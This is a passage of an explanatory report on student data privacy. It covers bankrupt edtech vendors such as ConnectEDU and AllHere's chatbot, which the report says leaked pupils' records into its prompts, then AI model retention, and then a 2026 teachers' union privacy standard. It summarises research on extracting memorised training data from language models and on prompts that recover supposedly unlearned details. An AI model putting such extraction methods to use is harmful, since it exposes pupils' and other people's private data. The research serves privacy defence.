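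Concentration does make a lawsuit more worthwhile, because the fifty class actions have a single main defendant with a wealthy owner, whereas the government could collect nothing from Edmodo. But a judgment would compensate people for records already stolen, and many of their schools would probably still be using PowerSchool by then.

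## What happens to student data when the vendor goes out of business

Edmodo could not pay its penalty, but the FTC's order still required it to destroy children's data. Two other vendors failed without such an order. ConnectEDU, a college-planning company, went bankrupt in 2014, and its student records passed to the companies that bought its business. AllHere closed in 2024, a few months after it launched an AI chatbot for the Los Angeles schools. When a vendor fails, its staff leave and its remaining money goes to creditors, while the student data stays on rented servers until someone deletes or buys it.

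### ConnectEDU's records as an asset

ConnectEDU ran websites where students from middle school to college could plan courses, build résumés and look for work. The company claimed 20 million registered learners and 5,000 educational institutions, according to Campus Technology's *Beleaguered ConnectEDU Faces Data Decision in Bankruptcy Efforts* (2014). Some students entered their own details, and schools supplied other records under contract. Molnar's *Millions of Student Records Sold in Bankruptcy Case* (2014) reported that a record could include test scores, a learning disability, a home address and a date of birth.

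The company's privacy policy promised that in a sale, users would get "reasonable notice and an opportunity to remove personally identifiable data", according to the law firm Hunton. The same part of the policy called the information collected through the website "a trade secret of ours".

On April 28, 2014, ConnectEDU filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company reorganise or sell itself under court supervision. The first planned buyer was North Atlantic Capital, a venture capital fund in Maine, according to Education Week.

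When an American company files for bankruptcy, nearly everything it owns goes into an estate used to pay its creditors. Whoever sells these assets is supposed to raise as much as possible, and customer records may be among the few things worth buying. ConnectEDU's student records and school contracts made up a substantial part of its remaining value.

Section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code limits a bankrupt company's sale of personal data. If the company's privacy policy prohibits transferring personal data to outsiders, it may sell the data only in a way that is consistent with the policy, or after a judge approves the sale at a hearing. Before approving the sale, the judge must have advice from a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent person who examines how the sale would affect customers' privacy.

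This limit has two weaknesses for schools. It depends on the company's own policy, so a vendor avoids it by reserving the right to transfer data in a sale. ConnectEDU's policy was harder to classify because it allowed a sale but attached conditions. The Code also defines personal information as what an individual supplies to get a product for personal, family or household use, so a judge could decide that it doesn't cover records a school uploaded.

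### The FTC's letter to the court

On May 22, Jessica Rich, head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, sent the bankruptcy court a letter approved by all five commissioners. She warned that the terms of the sale did not give users the notice or choice that ConnectEDU had promised, and that the sale could violate the FTC Act and the Bankruptcy Code. The FTC had raised similar concerns in the bankruptcies of the Borders bookshops and XY Magazine. Tech Bankruptcy's *FTC to the Bankruptcy Court* (2014) reports that the agency also filed a formal objection.

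The agency asked the court to choose one of three remedies. ConnectEDU could destroy all the personal data, it could tell users about the sale and let them delete their records, or the court could have a privacy ombudsman appointed.

None of this happened before the sale. Wojciech Jung, ConnectEDU's lead bankruptcy lawyer, told Molnar that the company had no employees when it filed. That explanation is hard to accept. *Student Data and Corporate Bankruptcy* (2014) reports that ConnectEDU had shed 55 of its 65 staff, which would have left ten. One of the buyers also said it had taken on key members of the team. An ombudsman would have come from outside the company anyway.

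### Notice after the sale

In June 2014 Symplicity bought ConnectEDU's career service for college students and alumni. Graduation Alliance, which specialised in helping dropouts return to school, bought the Connect! planning site and the contracts with Seattle, Miami-Dade and the Texas Education Agency. The buyers then had to notify the people whose records they had already received.

Graduation Alliance notified nearly 500,000 Connect! users at the end of September, three months after it announced the purchase. Fewer than 1% asked it to delete their records. The rest were not necessarily content, since some had opened their accounts up to twelve years earlier and the message came from a company they had not signed up with. The new owner kept the data of anyone who ignored the message. The later Edmodo order instead required deletion if a parent or school didn't reply.

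Seattle's school district had more power than an individual user because its contract let it demand deletion. It did so when ConnectEDU went bankrupt in the spring, but it had to wait until the new owner, Graduation Alliance, received the data. The district repeated its demand on October 13, and on October 28, six months after the bankruptcy filing, Graduation Alliance reported that it had destroyed the records. Officials had assured the district that the data was secure in the meantime. Carmen Rahm, the district's chief information officer, said Graduation Alliance's emails to Seattle parents had raised questions and concerns.

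The public learned of the transfer because bankruptcy cases take place in open court. When a healthy company buys another, the data usually moves without any public filing.

### A chatbot called Ed

AllHere was a Boston start-up whose main product sent automated text messages to the families of absent pupils. Joanna Smith-Griffin, a former teacher, founded it in 2016. The Los Angeles Unified School District, the second largest in the United States, chose AllHere over two other bidders to build an AI assistant. According to Seshadri, the contract was dated July 1, 2023, and the district was to pay $6.2 million over five years.

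The assistant, a cartoon sun named Ed, was supposed to answer questions about marks, attendance and assignments in many languages. Superintendent Alberto Carvalho unveiled it on March 20, 2024, and said 55,000 pupils in 101 schools could use it immediately. In fact, only a few schools tried it, each with a sample of pupils and parents.

On June 14, AllHere announced that it had furloughed most of its staff, about 50 people. Smith-Griffin had left. The district later said it had switched off the chatbot that same day because AllHere's employees were no longer there to monitor its answers. The district had paid about $3 million.

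Like inBloom, Ed depended on combining records from systems that were not built to work together. In *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (Young, 2024), education technology consultant Michael Feldstein called this "the well-known hard part of edtech". He saw no sign that AllHere had done it before, and guessed that it might cost ten times what the company was being paid.

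### What the engineer reported

A language model cannot look up a pupil's marks by itself. The software around it has to fetch them and put them into the prompt, the text sent to the model along with the user's question. A careful developer includes only the data needed to answer the question.

Chris Whiteley, AllHere's senior director of software engineering until the company laid him off in April 2024, said that the chatbot Ed put pupils' personal details into every prompt. *Whistleblower* (Keierleber, 2024), a report for the education news site The 74, describes Ed answering "Hello" with the student's grades and progress toward graduation. Ed also drew on data about everyone in a household, so if a mother of ten asked about her youngest son's timetable, Whiteley said, it processed the data of all ten children.

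The source code that Whiteley gave The 74 sent prompts to a Microsoft AI service that works with ChatGPT, as is typical for a product built on another company's model. Whiteley said that other outside companies, which Keierleber does not name, also received and logged students' information. According to Whiteley, seven out of eight requests went to servers abroad, in places such as Japan, Sweden and Canada.

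AllHere's contract barred it from storing student data outside the United States without the district's written consent. The routing alone may not have broken this term, because processing a prompt on a foreign server does not necessarily mean storing it there. Whiteley's claim about logs is more serious, because a log is a stored copy. The district's policy, issued that April, told staff not to put confidential information into AI tools. A spokesperson said the district had reviewed Ed closely for compliance with privacy law and that the contract required AllHere to comply too.

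Whiteley had reasons to dislike AllHere, which had laid him off and which he accused of abusive treatment. The code supports what he said about the prompts and the foreign servers. No inquiry has published findings on his other claims, and there is no public evidence that anyone stole or misused data from Ed. Hackers offered other Los Angeles student records for sale that June, but the district said it had found no link to AllHere.

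### Why the warning came through the press

In the weeks before AllHere collapsed, Whiteley wrote to the district, its inspector general and state education officials. He said none of them replied. The state education department told The 74 that it does not directly oversee schools' use of AI programs. Whiteley also could not file a complaint under FERPA, because only parents and students may do so.

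The 74 published his account on July 1. By the next day, when the inspector general's investigators interviewed him (Keierleber, 2024, *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data*), the chatbot was already off.

An insider can see things that parents can't, such as the contents of a prompt. If anyone had acted on Whiteley's emails, the district could have corrected the problem while AllHere still had engineers. No safeguard in the Illuminate case produced a similar warning, because the security firm reported its poor grade only to Illuminate. But whistleblowing depends on an employee who understands the fault and will risk speaking, and Whiteley spoke publicly only after losing the job.

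### Fraud charges, but no findings on the data

AllHere filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy on August 13, 2024. In Chapter 7, a trustee sells the company's remaining assets and the company closes. *Schools Chatbot Co. Seeks Liquidation Amid Data Concerns* (Russ, 2024) reports that AllHere had $1.75 million in liabilities. The largest creditor was Debra Kerr, a sales consultant and longtime associate of Carvalho, who said AllHere owed her a $630,000 commission on the Los Angeles deal.

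In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges of securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft against AllHere founder Smith-Griffin. Prosecutors allege that she inflated the company's finances to obtain nearly $10 million from investors. *AllHere Founder Faked Financial Consultant Emails, Defrauded Investors, Federal Prosecutors Allege* (Fittes, 2024) describes the alleged method. Smith-Griffin pleaded not guilty in December 2024. The court postponed hearings three times in 2025 while the two sides discussed a resolution, and as of March 2026 the case file showed no activity since September 2025.

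On February 25, 2026, the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office, and a house Kerr owned in Florida. Unnamed sources in Government Technology's *FBI Raids LAUSD Superintendent's Home in AI-Related Probe* said the searches concerned the AllHere contract and broadly involved financial issues. The school board put Carvalho on paid leave two days later. He denied any wrongdoing and has said he had no role in choosing AllHere. He resigned on June 21. He had not been charged with a crime at that time, according to Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino (2026), in *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure*.

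The inquiries into the data have produced no public findings. In July 2024 Carvalho promised a task force of outside experts and expected it to finish in about three months. Keierleber and Moore (2026) found in *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* that the task force had shared none nineteen months later, and that the inspector general's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 did not mention AllHere. The 74 asked the district for its contract records in September 2024. An official replied 17 months later, asking whether the reporters still wanted them.

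Investors' losses led to an indictment within five months of AllHere's collapse, but no authority is known to have brought a case over the pupils' data. In November 2024, Miami-Dade, where AllHere had abandoned a text-messaging contract, moved to bar the company from its schools for three years. The ban could achieve very little because AllHere was already in liquidation.

### Which protections lasted

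The ownership clause in the Los Angeles contract seems to have worked. It made all project data the "exclusive property" of the district, and the assets reported in AllHere's bankruptcy did not include student data. They did include the website, the chatbot's source code and $2.88 million for the Los Angeles contract, according to Keierleber (2024), in *Ed tech startup behind L.A. schools' failed $6M AI chatbot*. The $2.88 million was the unpaid balance on the contract, which AllHere's former technology chief, Toby Jackson, admitted the company could not collect.

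Ownership of the chatbot was less clear. The district said it owned Ed, and the contract promised the district a 2% royalty if other districts used the tool, but AllHere listed the source code as its own asset. Even undisputed ownership would have been of little use without engineers who understood the code. The district lost only the chatbot and kept the web portal, which gave families information in one place, and the original records in its own systems.

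Deletion is the weakest safeguard when a vendor fails. AllHere had to delete a pupil's information if the district asked, but it is not publicly known whether the district asked or whether anyone confirmed that the data was deleted. By September 2024 the company had $18,000 in savings and very few employees. It could not open Smith-Griffin's work laptop because she had refused to give up the password. A company in that state cannot credibly certify that it has no student data left. A clause binding AllHere also may not have covered the logs that Whiteley said other companies kept.

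A buyer's duties mattered only for ConnectEDU, because nobody took over AllHere's chatbot. Graduation Alliance carried out Seattle's deletion order, so the district's contractual right survived the sale, although it was useless for the months in between. The privacy policy's promise to individual users was only partly kept, since they were notified after the sale. Later in 2014, the Student Privacy Pledge and California's student privacy law both addressed this by letting a buyer keep pupils' data only if the buyer was bound by the same rules.

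### What a district would have needed before signing

Courts generally will not enforce a clause that ends a contract because the vendor files for bankruptcy, so a district may not be able to rely on one to get student data deleted. A ban on transferring the contract to a buyer without the district's consent may also fail, because a bankruptcy trustee can often transfer contracts despite such terms. A district is better off with a contract that lets it demand deletion at any time, for any reason, and that sets earlier triggers for deletion, such as mass layoffs or the departure of key engineers. The district should also own the data outright, so that a trustee has less to sell.

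The district also needs to be able to delete the data itself. If the vendor's software runs in a cloud account that the district controls, officials can cut off the vendor's access and erase the data without waiting for a bankrupt company or its buyer. Seattle would not then have had to wait until October. For a chatbot, the district would also need to hold the account with the AI model company, or have a contract that lets it order every outside recipient to delete prompts and logs. James Wiley, a market researcher who read the AllHere contract, told Young that some of the data the chatbot needed "isn't even called out in the contract". Deleting everything would first have required a complete list of the data and its recipients.

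This costs money, and a small district may not have staff who can manage a cloud account. It could instead hold back a final payment until an outsider confirms that the data has been deleted, which gives even a failing company some reason to delete it. Los Angeles limited its financial loss in a similar way, by paying for work in stages and stopping at about half the contract's value.

Closer checks on the vendor's finances would have helped with ConnectEDU more than with AllHere. If the indictment is right, Smith-Griffin deceived professional investors who had good reason to examine the accounts, and a school purchasing office would probably have been deceived too. The technical faults were easier to find. A tester who typed "Hello" into Ed and read what the software sent to Microsoft would have seen a pupil's grades. Los Angeles could have required that test before the March launch, using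 records for invented pupils, and repeated it whenever AllHere changed the code.

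## What AI model companies hold that earlier vendors did not

When AllHere's chatbot answered a pupil in Los Angeles, it sent her details to a model that another company ran. PowerSchool and Illuminate also used outside firms, but those firms mostly stored files or recorded clicks. A company that runs an AI model receives whatever the pupil writes and may be able to train the model on it. An engineer can delete a row from a database, but nobody has a dependable way to remove one pupil's essay from a trained model.

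Essays are also harder to de-identify than marks. FERPA, the Student Privacy Pledge and the 2020 National Data Privacy Agreement all let vendors use data more freely once they have removed whatever identifies the pupil. Software can delete a column of names, but it can't easily remove every identifying detail from an essay. If a pupil writes about keeping goal for the only girls' football team in a small town, her classmates will know the essay is hers even without her name on it. A vendor that keeps "de-identified" essays may therefore still be keeping education records under FERPA.

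### The copies of one essay

Suppose a fourteen-year-old pastes an essay about her grandfather's emigration into a tutoring app that her district pays for, and asks how to improve it. The app runs on an OpenAI model through the company's API, which lets other firms' software send text to the model and get an answer back. Copies of the essay soon exist in several places, and OpenAI publishes how long it keeps the ones on its own servers.

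| Copy | Who controls it | How long it lasts | Does the school's deletion request reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| App's database | App company, on the school's instructions | As long as the contract allows | Yes, if the contract provides for deletion |
| App's backups | App company | Until the company overwrites them | Often late, and only if the company's deletion schedule includes backups |
| Conversations and files stored with OpenAI | App company | For most features, until the app company deletes them | Only if the app company acts on it there too |
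| App's notes about the pupil | App company | Until the company deletes them | Only if the company treats the notes as her data |
| OpenAI's abuse-monitoring log | OpenAI | Normally up to 30 days | Probably not, but the log usually expires first |
| Copies held for a safety or legal reason | OpenAI | As long as the reason lasts | No |
| Training file, if anyone makes one | Whoever trains the model | Until that company deletes it | Yes, if the company recorded whose work is in it |
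| Weights of a model trained on the essay | Whoever trains the model | As long as the model exists | No |

Any earlier vendor would have held the database and the backups. Whether OpenAI stores conversations depends on how the app company built the app. A language model doesn't retain a conversation between requests, so the app either resends the earlier messages each time or has OpenAI store them. The app may also have OpenAI hold a vector store, an index that lets software find passages by meaning instead of exact words. The app company can delete all of this, but the district has no login to do so.

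An app may write short notes about each pupil and add them to later prompts, a feature AI companies call memory. After processing a pupil's essay, it might record that she struggles with conclusions and that her grandfather has died. Deleting the essay would not delete these notes unless the company had linked them to it. FERPA probably covers the notes, since they relate directly to her and the company maintains them for the school, but a contract that requires the company to delete "student work" may not cover them.

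OpenAI can keep its logs beyond 30 days if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Keeping them longer makes sense if, for example, a pupil's essay describes a plan to hurt a classmate. But OpenAI decides when the exception applies, and its customer is the app company, so the school might never find out that a pupil's work was kept.

### What a model memorises

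A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. They don't store a pupil's data as a separate record that an engineer could find and delete. But a model can sometimes reproduce passages of its training data word for word, which researchers call memorisation.

Researchers usually measure memorisation by trying to extract training text from a model. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test. The tester takes a passage of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the training data and gives the model the first 50. If the model produces the other 50 exactly, the passage counts as extracted.

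*Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) distinguishes between text that a model reproduces from its weights and text that the software supplied in the prompt, the chat history or a retrieved file. A chatbot could repeat a pupil's address in either way. AllHere's chatbot could state a pupil's grades because the software put them into the prompt. A company can fix that by deleting the source, but this doesn't remove text from the weights.

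The clearest evidence of memorisation concerns books. Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract eleven copyrighted books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. Most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of two books. These results may not hold for the newer models that companies have since released. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports tests on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Two of them, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised most of several books.

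Famous books are a poor guide to whether a model will memorize a school essay, because copies and quotations of them appear all over the web. In *Hubble*, a more useful experiment, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data that included biographies of invented people, each with nine details such as a birthday, a university and an email address. They chose at random whether each biography appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

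The researchers then acted as an attacker trying to learn a person's missing details. With the larger model and the smaller body of text, 16 appearances were enough for almost complete success if the attacker already knew most of the other facts. An attacker who had only the name did much worse. Training on the larger body of text weakened memorisation. The finished model did not retain planted texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it retained more than usual when they appeared only in the last quarter. Rewording the biographies each time did not prevent the leak.

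Wei and colleagues also planted chat logs under invented usernames. Their models did little better than chance when asked to pick a user's interests and background from ten options. When the models had to match a description to one of ten usernames, their best score was 34%, against 10% for guessing, on chats that had appeared 64 times. What users confide in a chat therefore seems harder to recover than an email address, though the researchers stress that such tests show only the minimum a model has memorised.

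Based on these findings, a large commercial model would be unlikely to reproduce word for word an essay that appeared only once in its training data. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the larger Hubble models. The risk is greater when an app company fine-tunes a model, which means continuing its training on the company's own, much smaller collection of text, such as a year of pupils' essays. Memorisation works somewhat differently in fine-tuning, but the pupils' work would come last in training and make up most of the new text.

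Tests on chatbots trained this way support this. In *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026), up to 67% of the values, such as phone numbers, that researchers extracted without a hint were real ones from the training dialogues. With part of a dialogue as a hint, the figure reached 100% in the best case. These percentages measure how many of the extracted values were correct, not how much of the training data the researchers recovered.

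A product's design can also repeat personal details often enough for a model to memorize them. According to AllHere's former engineer, its chatbot put a pupil's details into every prompt, so her grades would have appeared in the logs each time she sent a message. There is no evidence that anyone trained a model on those logs. If a company had, her details would have appeared in the training data far more than 16 times.

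### Can a company make a model forget?

The sure way to remove an essay from a model is to retrain the model without it, which costs far too much to do for each deletion request. The FTC avoided this problem with Edmodo by ordering the company to destroy the whole model. Engineers have tried to develop a cheaper method, called unlearning, which adjusts a trained model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the text.

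In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 unlearning methods. They further trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on news articles and on staff emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron that a federal regulator had made public. Then they asked the model for named people's private details. They applied each method to a fifth of those details and asked again. To check whether the details were gone, they briefly retrained each model on 50 examples and asked a third time. For comparison, they prepared a model trained on the articles but not the emails.

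| Model | Details it gave when asked | Details it gave after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the emails, no unlearning | 14.5% | 60.6% |
| After training in reverse, to make the private text less likely | 0.5% | 54.3% |
| After scrambling how the model represents the private text internally | 0% | 18.3% |
| After teaching it random details instead, with extra training to preserve its other abilities | 40.7% | 65.1% |
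| Never trained on the emails | 0.02% | 13.1% |

Reverse training seemed to work until the researchers retrained the model, when more than half the details came back. A model never trained on the emails still reached 13%, perhaps because many work addresses follow a guessable pattern, so 13% is the fair target. Scrambling came close to that target but cut the model's score on questions about the news articles from 27.4 to 8.4, ruining it for ordinary use. Teaching the model random details made the leak worse.

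A company could therefore apply the reverse method, question its model, see none of the deleted details in the answers, and sign a certificate of deletion that looked truthful while most of those details remained recoverable. Everalbum and Clarifai reported destroying whole models, and outsiders had no way to confirm this except the companies' word. A claim of unlearning would be even harder to check, because the model would still exist.

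An attacker can sometimes recover deleted information without retraining the model. Chen and colleagues also tested prompts that included a few sample questions and answers. For a model trained to prefer a different answer, direct questions had recovered none of the details, but these prompts recovered about 31%. With reverse training, the figure was about 0.5%. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, prompts written to get around a model's training can still recover supposedly forgotten text. Further training on harmless related material can do the same, so an ordinary update might accidentally undo a deletion.

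Unlearning may still be good enough in some settings. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights a company has published, and some companies sell fine-tuning of models whose weights they keep private. If a company neither publishes the weights nor sells fine-tuning, the better unlearning methods may keep a pupil's details from casual users, though not reliably from someone determined to get them.

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that experiments have largely used small models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and that compressing a model to reduce the computing power it needs can also restore what it had unlearned. Unless better methods are developed, a school that wants to be able to delete an essay has to keep it out of training, and that depends mostly on the type of account.

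### What OpenAI's accounts allow

OpenAI sells the same models on very different terms depending on the type of account. Its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (June 2025) sets out the deletion and training rules for each type, and the company's API documentation gives the current rules for software companies.

| Account | Does OpenAI train on it? | What happens to the text |
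|---|---|---|
| Personal (Free, Plus, Pro) | Yes, unless the user opts out in the settings | The user can delete a chat, and OpenAI then erases it within 30 days |
| Team, for small organisations | No, by default | Each user decides what to keep, with the same 30 days after deletion |
| Enterprise and Edu | No, by default | The organisation's administrators decide, with the same 30 days after deletion |
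| API | No, unless the customer opts in | Logs normally last up to 30 days, and stored files and conversations can last much longer |
| API with zero data retention | No, unless the customer opts in | OpenAI logs no prompts or answers, with some exceptions |

An Edu account comes closest to the direct control that FERPA requires. OpenAI also offers organisations a data processing addendum, a contract that sets out its duties when it handles their data. A promise not to train "by default" still lets an administrator change the setting. A district can prevent this by banning training outright in its contract, a term Microsoft accepted in its 2026 agreement with teachers' unions. THE Journal's *Microsoft Highlights AI Safety in New Guide for Schools* (2026) reports that schools on those terms also control retention and deletion.

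Zero data retention is the strongest setting OpenAI offers, and a vendor can easily overstate it. Customers need OpenAI's approval to use it, and a company that turns it on for its whole organisation can still turn it off for a single project. Even with the setting on, features that store files, search indexes or saved conversations keep their contents until the customer deletes them. An app company could therefore truthfully tell a district that it has zero data retention while OpenAI holds a searchable index of the district's essays. The district would learn more by asking which features the app uses.

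OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps any suspect image for staff to review, whatever the retention settings. After giving written notice, it can also withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models to investigate or prevent severe risks. Staff may then read text that its software flags. If an app sends a pupil's words to an outside tool, the tool's owner applies its own retention rules.

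### Pupils with their own accounts

None of the terms for schools apply when a pupil signs in to a chatbot as a private customer. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) gives a sense of how often this may happen. In its April and May 2026 survey of 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17, 70% used AI for schoolwork. Among those users, 68% relied on general tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, and 14% used AI tutors such as Khanmigo.

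Common Sense Media did not ask what kind of account teenagers used, and some probably reached a general chatbot through a school login, so its figures on blocked tools are more informative. Of the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork, 44% had run into a block on a school network or device, and 59% of those then turned to a personal device. That is about a quarter of those who used AI for schoolwork, or roughly 18% of all teenagers. The block kept their work off the school's network, but the AI company still received it.

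A chat on a pupil's own account is probably not an education record, because neither the school nor anyone acting for it maintains the chat. State laws modelled on California's do not cover general chatbots, and COPPA does not cover a fourteen-year-old, though the FTC could still act if the company broke its own privacy promises. The pupil can tell the company to delete her data, but the school cannot. This gives her more direct control than she would have over a tutoring app, but only if she knows the settings exist and uses them.

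A teenager's parents may not know that she has a chatbot account. According to the Pew Research Center, 64% of teenagers say they use chatbots, while about half of parents say their teenager does.

Students also use AI privately on school systems. In *Hand in Hand*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) found that 31% of students who talked to AI for personal reasons did so on a device, tool or software their school provided. The survey reached 1,030 high school students in the summer of 2025, according to Government Technology. It also found that 42% of students said they or a friend had used AI for mental health support. A district's Edu account may therefore hold personal disclosures that no teacher asked for, and the district's administrators decide how long to keep them.

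Teachers can open the same gap. Chalkbeat's *AI tools and student data* (2024) notes that teachers can sign up for ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot with a personal email address, and that even platforms made for education let them join without prior approval. A teacher who pastes thirty pupils' essays into a personal account to draft comments has sent that work to a company under terms that no district official has read. Edmodo also grew through teachers signing up on their own, but the FTC could at least treat it as a service for schools.

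### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

A court order may prevent a company from keeping its promises to delete data. The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that OpenAI had trained its models on the newspaper's work without paying and that the models could reproduce its articles. Users' chats might contain evidence of such copying. On May 13, 2025, federal magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve its output logs.

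The order covered chats that users had deleted, as Willison (2025) explained in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. It also covered temporary private chats and API traffic that OpenAI would normally have erased after 30 days. OpenAI said the order applied to Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and to ordinary API customers. It did not apply to Enterprise or Edu accounts, or to API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had stored nothing to preserve for them.

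If the tutoring app had used the ordinary API that summer, OpenAI would have had to keep the essay even if the district had asked the app company to delete it and the company had done everything right. The district was not a party to the lawsuit and had no contract with OpenAI. OpenAI also had to keep chats that pupils had deleted from personal accounts. The court chose to exempt Edu accounts, although OpenAI stored those conversations too.

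OpenAI appealed, calling the order an overreach. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that Wang approved an agreement between OpenAI and the news publishers on October 9, 2025, ending the dispute. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats had ended on September 26, but MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the company still had to preserve the output of certain accounts, as well as older data from outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

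OpenAI described the remaining data as limited and dating from April to September 2025. The data begins in April, before the order, presumably because chats users had deleted that month were still within the 30-day period when Wang ruled. The company said a small legal and security team kept the data under restricted access and could use it only to meet legal obligations.

Once a company has saved data for a court, other people can ask to see it. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes the company's fight against a demand for 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and lists court filings as recent as October 2026. OpenAI is a party to the case and presents its own side, but the conflict over the data has little to do with who is right. Courts have good reasons to preserve evidence, and a judge could order PowerSchool or any other vendor to keep its data too.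 An AI company's logs are more exposed to such orders because they can be evidence in disputes with authors, publishers or anyone else whose work the model may have copied.

### Old weaknesses, with more companies involved

Much of the risk in an AI service resembles the risk districts faced with Illuminate, which kept records for years after districts had left. OpenAI's older Assistants API stores conversations indefinitely unless the customer deletes them, and deletion takes 30 days. If the customer is an app company that fails, as AllHere did, it may have nobody left to delete them.

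The intruders who breached Illuminate used a former employee's access key. Companies that build on an AI model also use secret keys to reach their accounts, and someone who stole a key with enough permissions could probably read the conversations and files stored there. Using an advanced model would not make a student's essay any safer from this kind of theft. Laird and colleagues found that 28% of teachers who used AI for many school purposes reported a large-scale data breach at their school in 2024–25, compared with 18% of those who used it for few or none. AI may not have caused the difference, since schools that use a lot of AI probably use a lot of other software too.

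The chain of subprocessors is longer than before. The district hires an app company, which sends a student's essay to OpenAI, which uses subprocessors of its own. The app may also use other firms' tools. The district may have a contract only with the app company.

One complaint about AllHere was that its chatbot sent requests to servers abroad. OpenAI now lets companies that build on its API choose to have pupils' text stored and processed in the United States, at a 10% surcharge for eligible models released since March 5, 2026. This option doesn't cover account details and usage statistics, which OpenAI may keep elsewhere. The app company has to select the American region, so a district that wants its pupils' essays to stay in the United States would need to require that setting in its contract.

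## The 2026 teachers' union agreement with Microsoft and Anthropic

In September 2026 Microsoft signed a contract that bars it from training AI models on data from its AI products for schools. Anthropic signed a version in November. Both companies signed with the National Academy for AI Instruction, a teacher-training body that the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with about 1.8 million members, set up with AI companies' money. The contract, the Academy's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), differs from the account settings that AI companies offer because a school district can write the contract's terms into its own agreement with a company and sue if the company breaks them.

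### How a union came to write the terms

The AFT published nine principles for technology in schools in 2024. A year later it founded the academy with its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), and with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Sparks (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* that the partnership is worth $23 million over five years. According to K-12 Dive, the academy aims to train more than 400,000 teachers by 2030.

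The academy also drew up "gold standards" on safety and privacy for companies that want to work in schools. In May 2026 the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, told Education Week that the companies had kept their promise not to influence the training curriculum. They had been slower to accept the standards, which would require them to change their products.

Weingarten signed for the academy on September 7, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, signed for the company. They announced the deal two days later, about a week after New York City suspended most pupils' use of AI in school. Anthropic's agreement took effect on November 10, according to *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026).

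OpenAI helped found the academy but is not known to have signed the standard. In September, Weingarten said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both "expressed willingness" (Gioino, 2026, *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate*). By December 2, only Anthropic had followed Microsoft (Keierleber, *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*). Google, the leading supplier of education technology to American schools, did not help found the academy and has not joined the standard either.

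### What the companies promised

The standard defines training as any use of data to alter an AI model's weights, parameters or behaviour. A company may not train on what pupils and teachers type or upload, or on what the software answers. It also may not train on de-identified copies of this data or artificial data generated from it. If Microsoft made the ten-year-old's arithmetic app, it could not train a model on her answers, even to improve the hints the app gives her own school. The FTC's order against Edmodo had not settled whether a company could do this.

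The exception is for safety and security. A company may process pupils' data to detect or prevent harms such as self-harm, grooming, violent threats or a break-in to its systems. It may also use the data to improve a specific safety classifier, a model that sorts dangerous messages from harmless ones. It must use the minimum data necessary, and it bears the burden of showing that each use qualifies. An exception like this is sensible, because a classifier trained without examples of how thirteen-year-olds write about hurting themselves may fail to detect such messages. But this means the messages that can lawfully be used to train a model are pupils' most sensitive ones, and a deletion request can't remove them from the trained model.

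For everything else, a district sets its own retention periods and can start a deletion itself. The company then has up to 180 days to clear its active systems. Backups also have a 180-day limit, and the wording is unclear about whether the two periods overlap. If they don't, an essay could survive for almost a year. By comparison, OpenAI's limit for Edu accounts is 30 days, and the shared 2020 contract allows vendors 60. A district with better terms keeps them, since the standard may not be used to weaken existing protections.

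Other clauses deal with failures that earlier vendors made familiar:

- The company must report a breach within 72 hours of learning of a confirmed or reasonably suspected one. Illuminate took months.
- It must publish a list of the subprocessors that handle school data and offer advance notice of new ones. If a district objects and talks fail, it can cancel the affected product without penalty. Had PowerSchool owed Chicago this duty, Heap's name should have been on a public list.
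- Its staff must use a second login check, it must end departing employees' access within 24 hours, and it must encrypt backups. The lack of the first exposed PowerSchool, and Illuminate failed at the other two.
- A district can export its data at any time, free, in common file formats. This removes one of the obstacles to leaving a vendor such as PowerSchool.

The bans on training and on selling data never expire. The duty to delete on request lasts for two years after the contract ends, or for as long as the company holds the data if that is longer. The clauses on reporting breaches conflict. One requires the company to report a breach for as long as it holds the data, while another ends that duty after two years even if the company still has the data. This could matter a great deal, because a vendor may keep records long after a district has left, as Illuminate did.

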